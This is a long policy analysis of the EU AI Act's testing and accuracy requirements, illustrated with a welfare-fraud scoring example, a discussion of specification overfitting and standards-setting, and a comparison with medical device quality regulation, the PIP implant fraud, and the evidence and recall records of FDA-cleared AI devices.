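So the claim holds for providers. Whether one reads the omission as deliberate or as a drafting gap depends on how much weight one gives the preamble, but the articles suggest that legislators meant to control harm and leave usefulness to the market. Product safety law usually works this way. A toaster manufacturer does not have to prove that its product improves lives, because people who do not want a toaster need not buy one. Someone claiming welfare benefits, however, has no such choice about the agency's software. European medical device law also protects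 people who rarely choose the product themselves, and it does require evidence of clinical benefit.

### The assumption that AI works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that policymakers and scholars debate whether AI is ethical without first asking whether it works. Their taxonomy of failures includes tasks that no system could perform (such as reading criminality from a face), faulty engineering, products that break down in real use, and exaggerated claims by vendors. In their view, a regulator who audits such products for fairness has already given too much credit to the vendor's claim that they work.

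The final Act addresses part of this complaint. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance, and Article 15 requires accuracy. Exaggerated advertising is also risky, because under the Act advertising helps define a product's purpose. These provisions deal reasonably well with bad engineering but less well with products meant for impossible tasks, because a provider can nearly always find something measurable that its product does achieve.

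The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble cites serious doubts about the technology's scientific basis. Elsewhere, the Act classes it as high-risk. A provider could test such a system by comparing its output with labels that other people attached to photographs of faces, and report excellent accuracy. The test would show that the system agrees with the labellers, who may not have known what the people in the photographs felt.

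AI has become far more capable since 2022, which weakens the argument where poor engineering caused the failures. But a more capable model still cannot extract a fact that its input does not contain. If two claimants submit identical forms and only one is lying about a lodger, no model can tell from the forms which one is lying.

### A welfare-fraud system

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to estimate the likelihood of fraud in 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. The software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. That is 80 fraudulent claims and 990 honest ones, so about 7% of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

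The software is still of some use to the agency. Investigators would find seven or eight frauds in every hundred flagged claims, compared with one in every hundred claims picked at random. Whether the 990 false flags matter depends mostly on what the agency does next. Asking a claimant for one more payslip is a nuisance, but suspending a payment can cause them to miss rent.

The declared accuracy would tell the agency very little, as a comparison with two other versions of the software shows:

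| Version | Fraud caught | Honest claimants flagged | Share of flags that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 990 | 7% | 89.9% |
| Stricter | 50 | 198 | 20% | 97.5% |
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 99.0% |

The most accurate version flags nothing. The original would look best if the provider reported only that it caught 80% of fraud, and worst if the provider reported only accuracy. Article 13 requires a statement of accuracy and its metrics, so it matters a great deal whether the provider must state the share of flags that are right. That share also varies with the amount of fraud, so a figure from one city may be misleading in another.

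The Act applies to this software. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The exemption for preparatory tasks is unavailable, even though an official makes the final decision, because the software scores individuals from their personal data, which is profiling. The provider could still argue that choosing whom to investigate is not assessing eligibility. If that argument fails, the provider assesses its own conformity under Annex VI.

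Article 9 would require the provider to treat false accusations as a risk to fundamental rights and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. The stricter version shows that a large reduction is feasible, though it misses 30 more frauds. The version that flags nobody reduces the risk to zero, so the article cannot sensibly require the largest possible reduction. Applying it requires a rule for how many missed frauds to accept for each false accusation avoided, and the Act does not provide one.

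Human oversight would probably protect claimants more. If an official examines each flag before anyone stops a payment, most of the 990 honest people flagged may never hear about it. But a reviewer who clears nine in ten false flags and upholds every correct one still leaves 99 honest people accused alongside 80 fraudsters. Reviewing that accurately takes time, which the provider cannot build into the product. The Act requires the deployer to assign competent people, but it does not specify how much time they must have for each file.

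The agency's assessment under Article 27 would have to describe the harm to wrongly flagged claimants and how they can complain. A claimant who lost money could demand an explanation of the software's role in the decision. The Act's strongest power for a case like this is that an authority can order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. To use that power, an authority would have to hear about the problem and treat 990 false flags as such a danger.

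Other laws may be more decisive than the AI Act. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because it did not fairly balance fighting fraud against protecting private life. The court assessed proportionality, which Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act do not require.

The Act would therefore probably change how the agency uses the software, without forbidding its use. No article requires the provider to calculate whether the savings exceed the cost of the investigations. Suppose that each detected fraud saves €2,000 and each investigation costs €150. The agency spends €160,500 on 1,070 investigations to save €160,000. Unless the software also deters fraud, the agency loses €500, and 990 honest people have come under suspicion for no benefit.

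### Specification overfitting

Regulators might not be able to solve these problems just by choosing better metrics and setting firm thresholds. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers translate a broad requirement such as fairness into a number, and then tune the system to improve that number. Specification overfitting occurs when the number improves while the system gets worse at its main task or on other requirements. It is Goodhart's law applied to the tests that regulators and researchers add to ordinary measures of accuracy.

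For example, suppose the fraud software screens 2,000 migrants and 8,000 other claimants, with 1% fraud in each group. It flags 20% of honest migrants (396 people) and 7.5% of the other honest claimants (594). If a standard then requires these rates to be equal, the provider could work on the errors that affect migrants, or it could flag other claimants at random until 20% of the honest ones are flagged too. The second method takes little work and meets the standard, but it raises the number of honest people flagged from 990 to 1,980, catches about two more frauds, and doesn't help migrants.

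Roth and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly assumes that every requirement has a metric which measures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy a metric will not harm the system overall. The first assumption is doubtful for fairness, because the usual measures of fairness conflict. When groups differ in their true rates of fraud, for example, an imperfect system generally cannot give them equal error rates and also make a given risk score mean the same thing for each group. Someone therefore has to make a moral choice between the two.

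Their second point is only partly right. Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance between them, which is a warning against this sort of tuning. The provider that doubled its false flags would also have created a new risk to fundamental rights. But Article 9 sets no numerical threshold, so an assessor will probably find a numerical fairness test easier to check than the duty to strike a balance.

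The evidence for the problem comes from a survey of 74 papers, selected as the most cited relevant work by field and year in major AI conferences and journals from 2018 to mid-2023. Of these, 62 tried to improve a system's score on some additional requirement, and 48 examined how this affected other measures. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use such scores, and only one made a concrete recommendation for getting a better system overall.

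These counts cover what researchers reported. They don't measure how often specification overfitting occurs, because the survey didn't rerun any of the systems. Heavily cited academic papers are also a poor guide to commercial products, where overfitting could be more or less common. Companies that need to pass an assessment have more reason than academics to optimize for a metric, but they also have customers who complain when the product stops working. Most of the papers reported more than one additional metric, which gives readers some chance of noticing the damage from overfitting.

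*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), in MIT Technology Review, describes a model that the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data and the difference shrank, but a pilot on live applications revealed new biases, and the city abandoned the model. Either overfitting or a change in who was applying could explain the new biases.

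### Who fills the gaps

Standards committees will write many of the missing metrics and methods. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) predicted that the real rule-making would happen there. They objected that private standards bodies had little experience of fundamental rights, and that consumer and civil society groups lacked the means to take part on equal terms. A committee that decides how many honest claimants a fraud detector may flag needs knowledge beyond engineering, and arguably a mandate from voters.

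Time pressure has probably made broad participation harder. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the AI committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group writes faster, but newcomers have less chance to influence its work.

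Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, which led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, sought public access to these experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and their minutes and working documents. The group had asked the European Commission for some of this material in May 2025. According to the Commission, its officials replied that they did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

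The Commission does have some influence over the standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the AI committee, where they explain the law and comment on drafts but don't vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the Act. The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard that protects people too little, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after it is cited. But if a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the Act's requirements, the Commission believes it has no power to interfere with the technical content. Where the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, a wide range of technical content will meet that requirement.

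European courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether that interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

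European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record attached to the European Commission's (2026) reply. Two days later she nevertheless published her request that the Commission make the development of AI standards more transparent. Minutes would be most useful for choices such as a permitted rate of false flags, because a finished standard includes only the number the committee chose, without the ones it rejected.

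## Medical device factories: compliant quality systems and faulty products

Medical device makers have worked under compulsory quality systems for decades, so their record gives some idea of what a standard like EN 18286 might achieve for AI. These systems make sense, because a factory that checks its suppliers, trains its staff and investigates complaints is less likely to make mistakes. But auditors mostly see procedures and records, and a factory with excellent records can still sell a bad infusion pump.

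### How ISO 13485 departs from ISO 9001

ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, has the subtitle "Requirements for regulatory purposes". Its structure follows an older edition of ISO 9001. In 2000 ISO rewrote ISO 9001 to put more emphasis on customer satisfaction and continuous improvement. According to Barbara-Helene Smith, in *Developing a Comprehensive Quality System*, ISO 13485 diverged from ISO 9001 in 2003 because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and many people in the industry did not think regulatory compliance required this emphasis.

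ISO 9001 requires a firm to monitor how its customers perceive it, while ISO 13485 requires the firm to show that it has met customers' requirements. Swanson (2022), in *The Differences and Similarities between ISO 9001:2015 and ISO 13485:2016*, calls this a minor difference, since firms have to find out what customers need under either standard. The difference can still matter. Suppose a hospital orders infusion pumps that deliver a drug within 5% of the set rate, and the pumps do so, but the nurses hate the menus. The maker has to find out that the nurses are unhappy under ISO 9001, but under ISO 13485 it can just show that the pumps meet the 5% requirement.

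The 2016 edition of ISO 13485 puts more emphasis on users than the previous edition did. Hoxey, a former chair of the committee responsible for the standard, notes in *Expert Commentary on BS EN ISO 13485:2016* that firms must now include usability among the requirements for a new design, identify any training users need, and connect feedback to risk management. A menu that leads a nurse to enter ten times the right dose would therefore be a quality problem, but one that only wastes her time might not be. Hoxey also points out that regulators can count as customers, because they receive the reports a firm's compliance work produces.

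ISO 13485 requires firms to keep their quality system effective rather than improve it continually because, as Quality Magazine explains, a well-intended change may make a device less safe. This is reasonable for a pump that already works, since a friendlier screen might introduce a software fault. RAPS says the standard omits improvement, which is a slight overstatement, at least for the 2016 edition. That edition requires changes needed to maintain a device's safety and performance, though it doesn't require a firm with a safe pump to make it more pleasant to use.

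ISO 13485, the medical device standard, is stricter about risk than ISO 9001. Swanson warns that the general ISO definition of risk has no direct connection to harm, so a firm that uses it might let business risks influence which dangers it accepts. ISO 13485 instead ties risk to the device's safety and performance and to legal requirements, which is better for patients.

| Subject | ISO 9001:2015 | ISO 13485:2016 |
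|---|---|---|
| Customers | Monitor their perceptions and aim to satisfy them | Show that the firm has met their requirements |
| Improvement | Continual, including greater customer satisfaction | Keep the system effective and the device safe and working |
| Risk | Can include risks to the business | Safety, performance and legal requirements |
| Documents | The firm largely decides what it needs | The standard specifies many of them |

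The trade magazine Quality Digest said that a system can comply with the 2003 edition of ISO 13485 without being effective, and that device makers who had also studied ISO 9001 seemed to be ahead of those who had not. This was an impression, and better-run firms may simply be more likely to study a second standard.

### Fitness for use in American law

The FDA issued its own Quality System Regulation in 1996 and kept it in force until February 2026. The regulation used Juran's phrase "fitness for use" in its definition of quality, which covered the features and characteristics that bear on a device's ability "to satisfy fitness-for-use, including safety and performance" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020).

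The regulation also covered design, which earlier rules had not. Congress gave the FDA the power to regulate design in 1990, after findings that faulty design caused a significant proportion of recalls (FDA, 2024, preamble).

Defining quality as fitness for use did not ensure that inspectors enforced it that way. In October 2011 the FDA released *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality*, a report based on interviews with experts and anonymous companies, databases of recalls and adverse events, and published articles. Newberger's critical summary on a law firm's blog, *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality* (2011), lists a misalignment between quality outcomes and pure regulatory compliance among the report's main themes.

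The companies told the FDA that they often had to put compliance before quality. A lapse in compliance was more likely than a lapse in quality to bring a warning letter or a Form 483, on which inspectors list the violations they observed. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, inspectors rewarded compliance, so firms moved effort to it from quality.

Companies also complained that the FDA discouraged safety improvements. Suppose a pump maker realises that a stronger battery clip would prevent a rare failure. If it uses the stronger clip in new pumps, the FDA may ask it to update or recall the thousands already in hospitals. The company can avoid that expense by keeping the old clip, at least until a battery falls out.

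The interviewees were regulated companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation, so their account deserves some skepticism. But FDA officials had a similar worry. In 2009 the agency told firms to respond to a Form 483 within 15 working days. Steven Silverman, the agency's head of device compliance, feared that firms were hurrying to fix each listed item without looking for the underlying systemic problem, according to Citeline's *Root Cause Analysis A Key Element Of FDA’s ‘Case For Quality’*. For example, a firm that finds three unsigned training records could collect the signatures in an afternoon without taking the time to find out why nobody trains the night shift.

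### The disputed adverse-event figures

The 2011 report's evidence that quality was poor is weaker than its evidence about incentives. Its main finding on quality was that reports of serious adverse events had outpaced the industry's growth by 8% a year since 2001. Infection Control Today's *FDA Cites Gaps in Medical Device Quality* (2011) indicates that the comparison was with revenue. At that rate, reports per dollar of revenue double in nine years.

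Newberger objected that the FDA had not adjusted the figures for the number of devices in use, although the report itself recommended considering this. Revenue is a poor substitute for that number. Suppose a company sells 1,000 implants every year, all of them stay in patients, and 1% of the implants in use cause a serious problem each year. The company will receive 10 reports in the first year and 100 in the tenth, even though neither its sales nor the quality of its implants has changed.

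Other things could have raised the count too. The FDA had been urging firms to report more, and firms that feared a warning letter had reason to report doubtful cases. Reports also cover events that a device "may have caused", and people with heart devices are often seriously ill already. Newberger's objections show only that the figures could not establish whether the devices were safe. An agency would have needed better data on outcomes to measure quality by them instead of by compliance.

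### The Voluntary Improvement Program

The FDA launched its Case for Quality initiative in 2011. According to the agency's web page *Case for Quality*, the initiative treats compliance as a baseline and looks for practices that lead to better products. The page also reports that manufacturers that manage common quality risks tend to receive fewer complaints and have lower quality-related costs.

Even if quality pays for itself, firms needed encouragement, perhaps because there was no public information about which products were more reliable. In the 2011 interviews, companies said that without it, the market rewarded low cost and quick innovation instead. A hospital that cannot compare the failure rates of two pumps will probably buy the cheaper one.

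The number of warning letters the FDA sent to device companies fell from 213 in the 2012 fiscal year to 32 in 2018. FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Enforcement and Quality Report* (2018) connects the fall with the agency's decision to work more interactively with firms that broke the rules. The fall is therefore weak evidence that factories improved.

In 2018 the FDA and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership, piloted a different kind of assessment. The pilot had included 32 appraisals at 18 manufacturers, according to an FDA statement from that year quoted in Healthcare Packaging. It later became the Voluntary Improvement Program. FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023) describes the program's design.

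A factory applies, and the FDA checks that it has a good compliance record. The factory then pays for an appraisal by a team working under ISACA, the professional association that owns the assessment model. The appraisers interview staff, examine documents and compare the factory's practices with the model in 11 areas, such as governance and the use of measurements. The factory then writes its own improvement plan, discusses progress with the lead appraiser every quarter, and submits quality measures that it chose itself. The appraisal repeats each year.

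The appraisers do not check compliance or issue a rating or certificate, so a manager can admit to a weakness without expecting a warning letter. Managers therefore have much less reason than usual to make the factory look better than it is. They still have some, because the FDA receives summary scores and may consider them when it plans inspections.

Participants also get regulatory benefits. In the FDA webinar *The Voluntary Improvement Program* (2024), agency adviser Erin Keith said that new participants get a two-year break from routine inspections, and that the FDA aims to review certain manufacturing changes in 10 days instead of 30. Participants' share of all notices of such changes had grown from less than 1% to about 38%, so firms evidently value the faster review. Because of the workload, the FDA has missed its 10-day target more often than it would like.

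About 120 factories had enrolled when the FDA assessed the program. Keith reported that, in a preliminary analysis, recalls, including those in the most serious class, had fallen faster at enrolled factories than at others. The participants she described also valued the change in culture, which made it easier to discuss quality problems openly.

This is encouraging, but it comes from an agency that helped to create the program, and it compares volunteers with everyone else. Volunteers need a good compliance record and managers willing to pay for an appraisal. A company whose managers have just decided to take quality seriously is likely to enrol, and its recalls would probably fall anyway. Volunteers are also inspected less often, which may affect the figures. If inspections sometimes uncover faults that lead to recalls, factories with fewer inspections will have fewer recalls even if their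 products are no better. The FDA could learn more by choosing at random which eligible applicants start this year and which start next year, and inspecting both groups equally often.

A smaller pilot enrolled seven manufacturers with existing compliance problems, which helps test whether the approach suits only good firms. MDIC's *ASC Program Pilot Study* reports that 79% of participants said the program had revealed ways to improve product quality, and that they resolved compliance problems in 30% less time. These results are mostly the participants' own judgements, but the factories also resolved their outstanding regulatory actions after the FDA reinspected them, which is stronger evidence than a survey. One participant said that the most useful changes were "surprisingly different from what we would have guessed" if they had started with compliance.

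### The quality rule of February 2026

On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced most of its 1996 regulation with ISO 13485. The current text, in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), does not define quality. It takes its definitions from ISO 13485 and the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, except where American law defines a term differently.

ISO's definition of quality has therefore replaced "fitness for use." The change is smaller than it sounds, because ISO counts implied needs as requirements. American device law now defines quality more broadly than the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which left out implied needs.

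The FDA describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar" when taken as a whole, and it kept the aim of safe and effective devices. Under the American rule, firms must read "safety and performance" in ISO 13485 as "safety and effectiveness". The distinction can matter to patients because a laser can perform correctly, by emitting the specified beam, without being effective at treating the disease.

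The FDA's account is convincing on the whole, since ISO 13485 had been moving closer to the American regulation with each edition, but some details differ. The old regulation required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The new one has no such explicit requirement, which the FDA defends as flexibility for firms. A small company may find fewer mistakes in its own pump design if the only reviewers are the people who drew it.

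The FDA has also limited its enforcement of duties to customers. ISO 13485 requires firms to look after property customers entrust to them, but the FDA intends to enforce this only where it affects the safety and effectiveness of devices. If a hospital sends a pump for repair and it comes back with a scratched case, the hospital will have to complain to the maker rather than the FDA.

The new rule does not remove the incentive that companies described in 2011. A device is still legally "adulterated" if its maker breaks any applicable requirement of the regulation, however well the device works, so a firm with limited time still has good reason to deal with a missing record before a nuisance that no rule covers.

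The FDA expects the change to save about $532 million a year after costs, largely because firms that sell both in America and abroad will no longer have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. It does not quantify any reduction in faulty devices. One commenter feared that the agency was starting to prioritize quick access over quality, which the FDA denied. The FDA also told manufacturers that a supplier's certificate may not give enough assurance without further evaluation.

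### Whether inspections predict recalls

If compliance were unrelated to product quality, factory inspection results would not help predict later faults. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested this by matching 4,767 FDA inspections with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006, according to Cutting Tool Engineering.

The researchers chose recalls as the outcome because the number of violations is ambiguous. An inspector may record fewer violations on a return visit because the factory has improved or because the inspection was less thorough. George Ball considered recalls more objective because they are difficult to manipulate.

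The researchers tested whether a plant's inspection result predicted its later risk of a recall, and whether this depended on how often the same investigator had been there before. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a statistical method for estimating how factors multiply the risk of an event over time. Their version allowed for several recalls at the same plant.

Inspection results predicted recalls, but much less reliably when the investigator had visited the plant before. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017) that results were "highly predictive" on an investigator's first visit. He also said that the risk of a recall rose with repeat visits by the same investigator, whatever the inspection result. After an investigator's third audit, the recall hazard was 57% higher, according to Citeline's *BFFs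 With FDA?*. That increase would raise a plant's annual chance of a recall from 10% to about 15%.

Ball suggested complacency as the explanation, and the researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). The estimate comes from the model, not from an experiment with actual rotations. The FDA may have sent the same investigators back to plants it already considered risky, which would produce some of the same pattern. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows that third or later visits made up only 285 of the 4,767 inspections, or 6%, so the evidence about long relationships between investigators and plants is fairly thin.

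Recalls are an imperfect measure as well. A careful company may recall a batch that a careless one would leave on the market, and the companies interviewed in 2011 admitted to avoiding changes that might trigger a recall. Still, the finding about first visits is hard to explain if inspections only measure paperwork. Compliance seems to be some evidence of the quality of a factory's products, and how strong that evidence is depends on who inspects the factory and how.

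### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body, and TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland also examined the implants' design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel from an established supplier. But PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel that it made from industrial silicone.

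PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the unapproved gel from TÜV Rheinland's auditors. This was not very difficult, because TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 in advance. In those years it neither examined PIP's business records nor had any of the implants tested. The auditors checked that PIP had a system for making implants to the approved design, which PIP was able to show them.

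American inspectors had found other problems at the factory, and in 2000 the FDA sent PIP a warning letter about how it made saline-filled implants, but this did not expose the silicone fraud. Surgeons in France later noticed that PIP's silicone implants ruptured unusually often. French inspectors found the unapproved material in March 2010, and the regulator took the implants off the market. In 2012 a British expert group under the surgeon Bruce Keogh concluded that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a serious long-term threat to health. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013.

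PIP had gone bankrupt, so some of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

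In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that national law governs when patients can claim damages from them.

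The judgment left national courts to decide what counted as evidence of a problem, and they reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In October 2018, France's highest civil court overturned a ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland in a case brought by other women, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent.

Part of the French dispute concerned whether PIP had bought enough approved gel for the implants it made. An auditor can check this with simple arithmetic. If a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each, it needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, at least 20 tonnes came from somewhere else, or from old stock that the auditor can ask to see. A fraudster can forge invoices, but the auditor can ask the supplier how much it sold.

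### Fraud and a defective target

PIP's implants did not comply with the law, so they are a poor example of a compliant product that failed its users. The law required PIP to make them from the materials in the approved design. That requirement was sound, because meeting it would have spared the women the industrial silicone. But the audit could not establish whether PIP met it, and PIP exploited this test gap by lying.

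The pump maker that leaves a weak battery clip alone presents a different problem, because it can do so without deceiving anyone or falsifying a record. More thorough audits would do little, since the company is responding to what the FDA rewards. To change that, the agency would have to make it less costly for firms to improve a device that already meets the rules.

To tell the two problems apart, we can ask whether the product would still have been faulty if the company had been honest and followed every requirement. If so, something is missing from the requirements or the incentives around them. If not, the requirements were probably adequate and the checking was not. By this test, PIP was a failure of checking, although lawmakers share some of the blame because EU law at the time allowed unannounced visits but did not require them.

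Customer satisfaction would have been a worse safeguard than the audit for most of PIP's history. A patient cannot see what is inside her implant and may be pleased with it for years before it ruptures. Evidence about how the implants performed in use, followed by an inspection of the materials, exposed the company.

### Unannounced audits after PIP

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. At least two auditors were to spend at least a day on site and check a recently made device against its approved documentation. The recommendation was not binding, but the Commission and national authorities could consider it when they supervised notified bodies.

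The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory but requires only one every five years. During these audits, the notified body must test a sample of the devices or of the production process. For devices in the highest risk class, its regular surveillance must also include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a comparison of the quantity of materials with the number of finished devices, which is the check relevant to the 30 tonnes of gel.

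The regulation also addressed the familiarity that Ball, Siemsen and Shah studied in America. A lead auditor generally may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. With one audit a year, that still allows three visits, and in the American study the recall hazard was 57% higher after the third visit.

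## AI medical devices: permission to sell and proof that patients benefit

A good quality system helps a factory build a device as designed, but the design may do nothing for patients. Regulators therefore have rules about the device as well as the factory. In the United States, the maker of a typical AI device has to show that the device is comparable to one already on the market. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires evidence of clinical benefit, although it gives makers considerable freedom to choose which benefit.

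### The 510(k) route

The usual American route takes its name from section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. About 98% of devices that need FDA review before sale go this way, according to Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. Guidance from AdvaMed (2021), a trade association of device makers, explains how the comparison works:

1. The maker chooses a "predicate", a device already on the market with the same intended use.
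2. It compares the technology of the two devices.
3. If the technology differs, the FDA considers whether the difference raises new questions of safety or effectiveness. If it does, the maker has to use a more demanding route.
4. If it does not, the maker submits evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. An FDA finding of "substantial equivalence" clears the device for sale.

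The more demanding routes are De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval, mainly for the riskiest devices. Both require the maker to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the 510(k) standard as comparative, with clinical data included "as appropriate".

Suppose a firm wants to sell software that reads brain scans and alerts a specialist to suspected strokes. The software's predicate does the same job with an older algorithm. The firm tests the new software on stored scans and shows that it finds as many strokes and sends alerts as quickly. It does not have to show that patients leave hospital less disabled. If the predicate's maker never showed this either, the FDA has cleared two products without either maker showing that the alerts help patients, and a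 third firm can use the second product as its predicate. This is a test gap, because a device can match its predicate without being effective.

### Clinical benefit in European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to gather enough clinical evidence for an assessor to judge whether a device is safe and achieves its intended clinical benefit. It defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, measured by outcomes that matter to patients, or on patient management or public health. Makers must also weigh a device's risks against its benefits, a step that Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act do not require.

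The definition includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so the maker of the stroke software could name accurate diagnosis as the benefit and support the claim with stored scans. It could also use clinical data from an equivalent device, or in some cases justify relying on laboratory tests. Trials on patients are normally compulsory only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, and the regulation exempts some of those. A European maker can therefore sometimes meet a more ambitious requirement with much the same evidence that it would send to the FDA. The regulation is meant to ensure benefit, but a gap in its drafting lets the maker decide how direct that benefit has to be.

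Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly notified bodies apply the requirement. Makers must publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which exclude most diagnostic software. Some older devices can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 under certificates issued before the regulation took full effect.

### Trials of cleared AI devices

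By 2024, a review in Nature Medicine had noted that some AI health tools had regulatory authorisation without clinical validation. In August 2026, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues published a larger count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They searched for registered trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

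Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered trial. Twelve of the trials had posted results, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 trials, and a process such as workflow in three. In the other three, it was something patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the 34 trials.

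The true number of trials is probably higher, because the researchers found registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they could not open, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the figures cannot show that AI devices have less evidence than other devices cleared by the same route. But outcome trials would be common only if the count were too low by a very large factor.

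### Whether missing validation predicts recalls

A device without a published trial may still work well, so researchers have looked for signs of problems after devices go on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It used the FDA's public summaries to classify each device's validation as absent, based on existing data, or based on a prospective trial.

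Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may arise because the FDA had cleared many of the AI devices recently, which left less time for later recalls before November 2024. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a first recall within a year of clearance.

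Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had recalls. At first sight their figures look much like those of Lee and colleagues:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
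| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

But Ren and colleagues also separated standalone software from products that combine software with hardware. Recalls affected 2.1% of the standalone software and 12.1% of the combinations, probably because hardware such as a scanner can overheat or break. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. After accounting for hardware and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it did not. The plausible ranges for these estimates were wide and overlapped almost entirely.

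In their headline result, devices for which the information was missing had a recall hazard 1.39 times as high as devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no increase. The researchers counted this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard was raised.

The model may also have adjusted for too much, because it included problems that users reported after sale. If poor validation leads to problems that then cause recalls, adjusting for those problems hides part of the effect of poor validation. Devices without validation clearly had more recalls, but it is uncertain how much of the difference is due to the missing studies.

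Even a reported study may offer little reassurance. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the same 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study, only four came with details of the study's design.

Recalls are a poor sign of harm, partly because careful companies recall more readily. If the stroke software and the radiologist both miss a stroke, nobody may ever connect the patient's disability with the software. A firm can also fix a fault with an ordinary software update, which Lee and colleagues did not count. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push such companies to launch too early, but these companies' products may also be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

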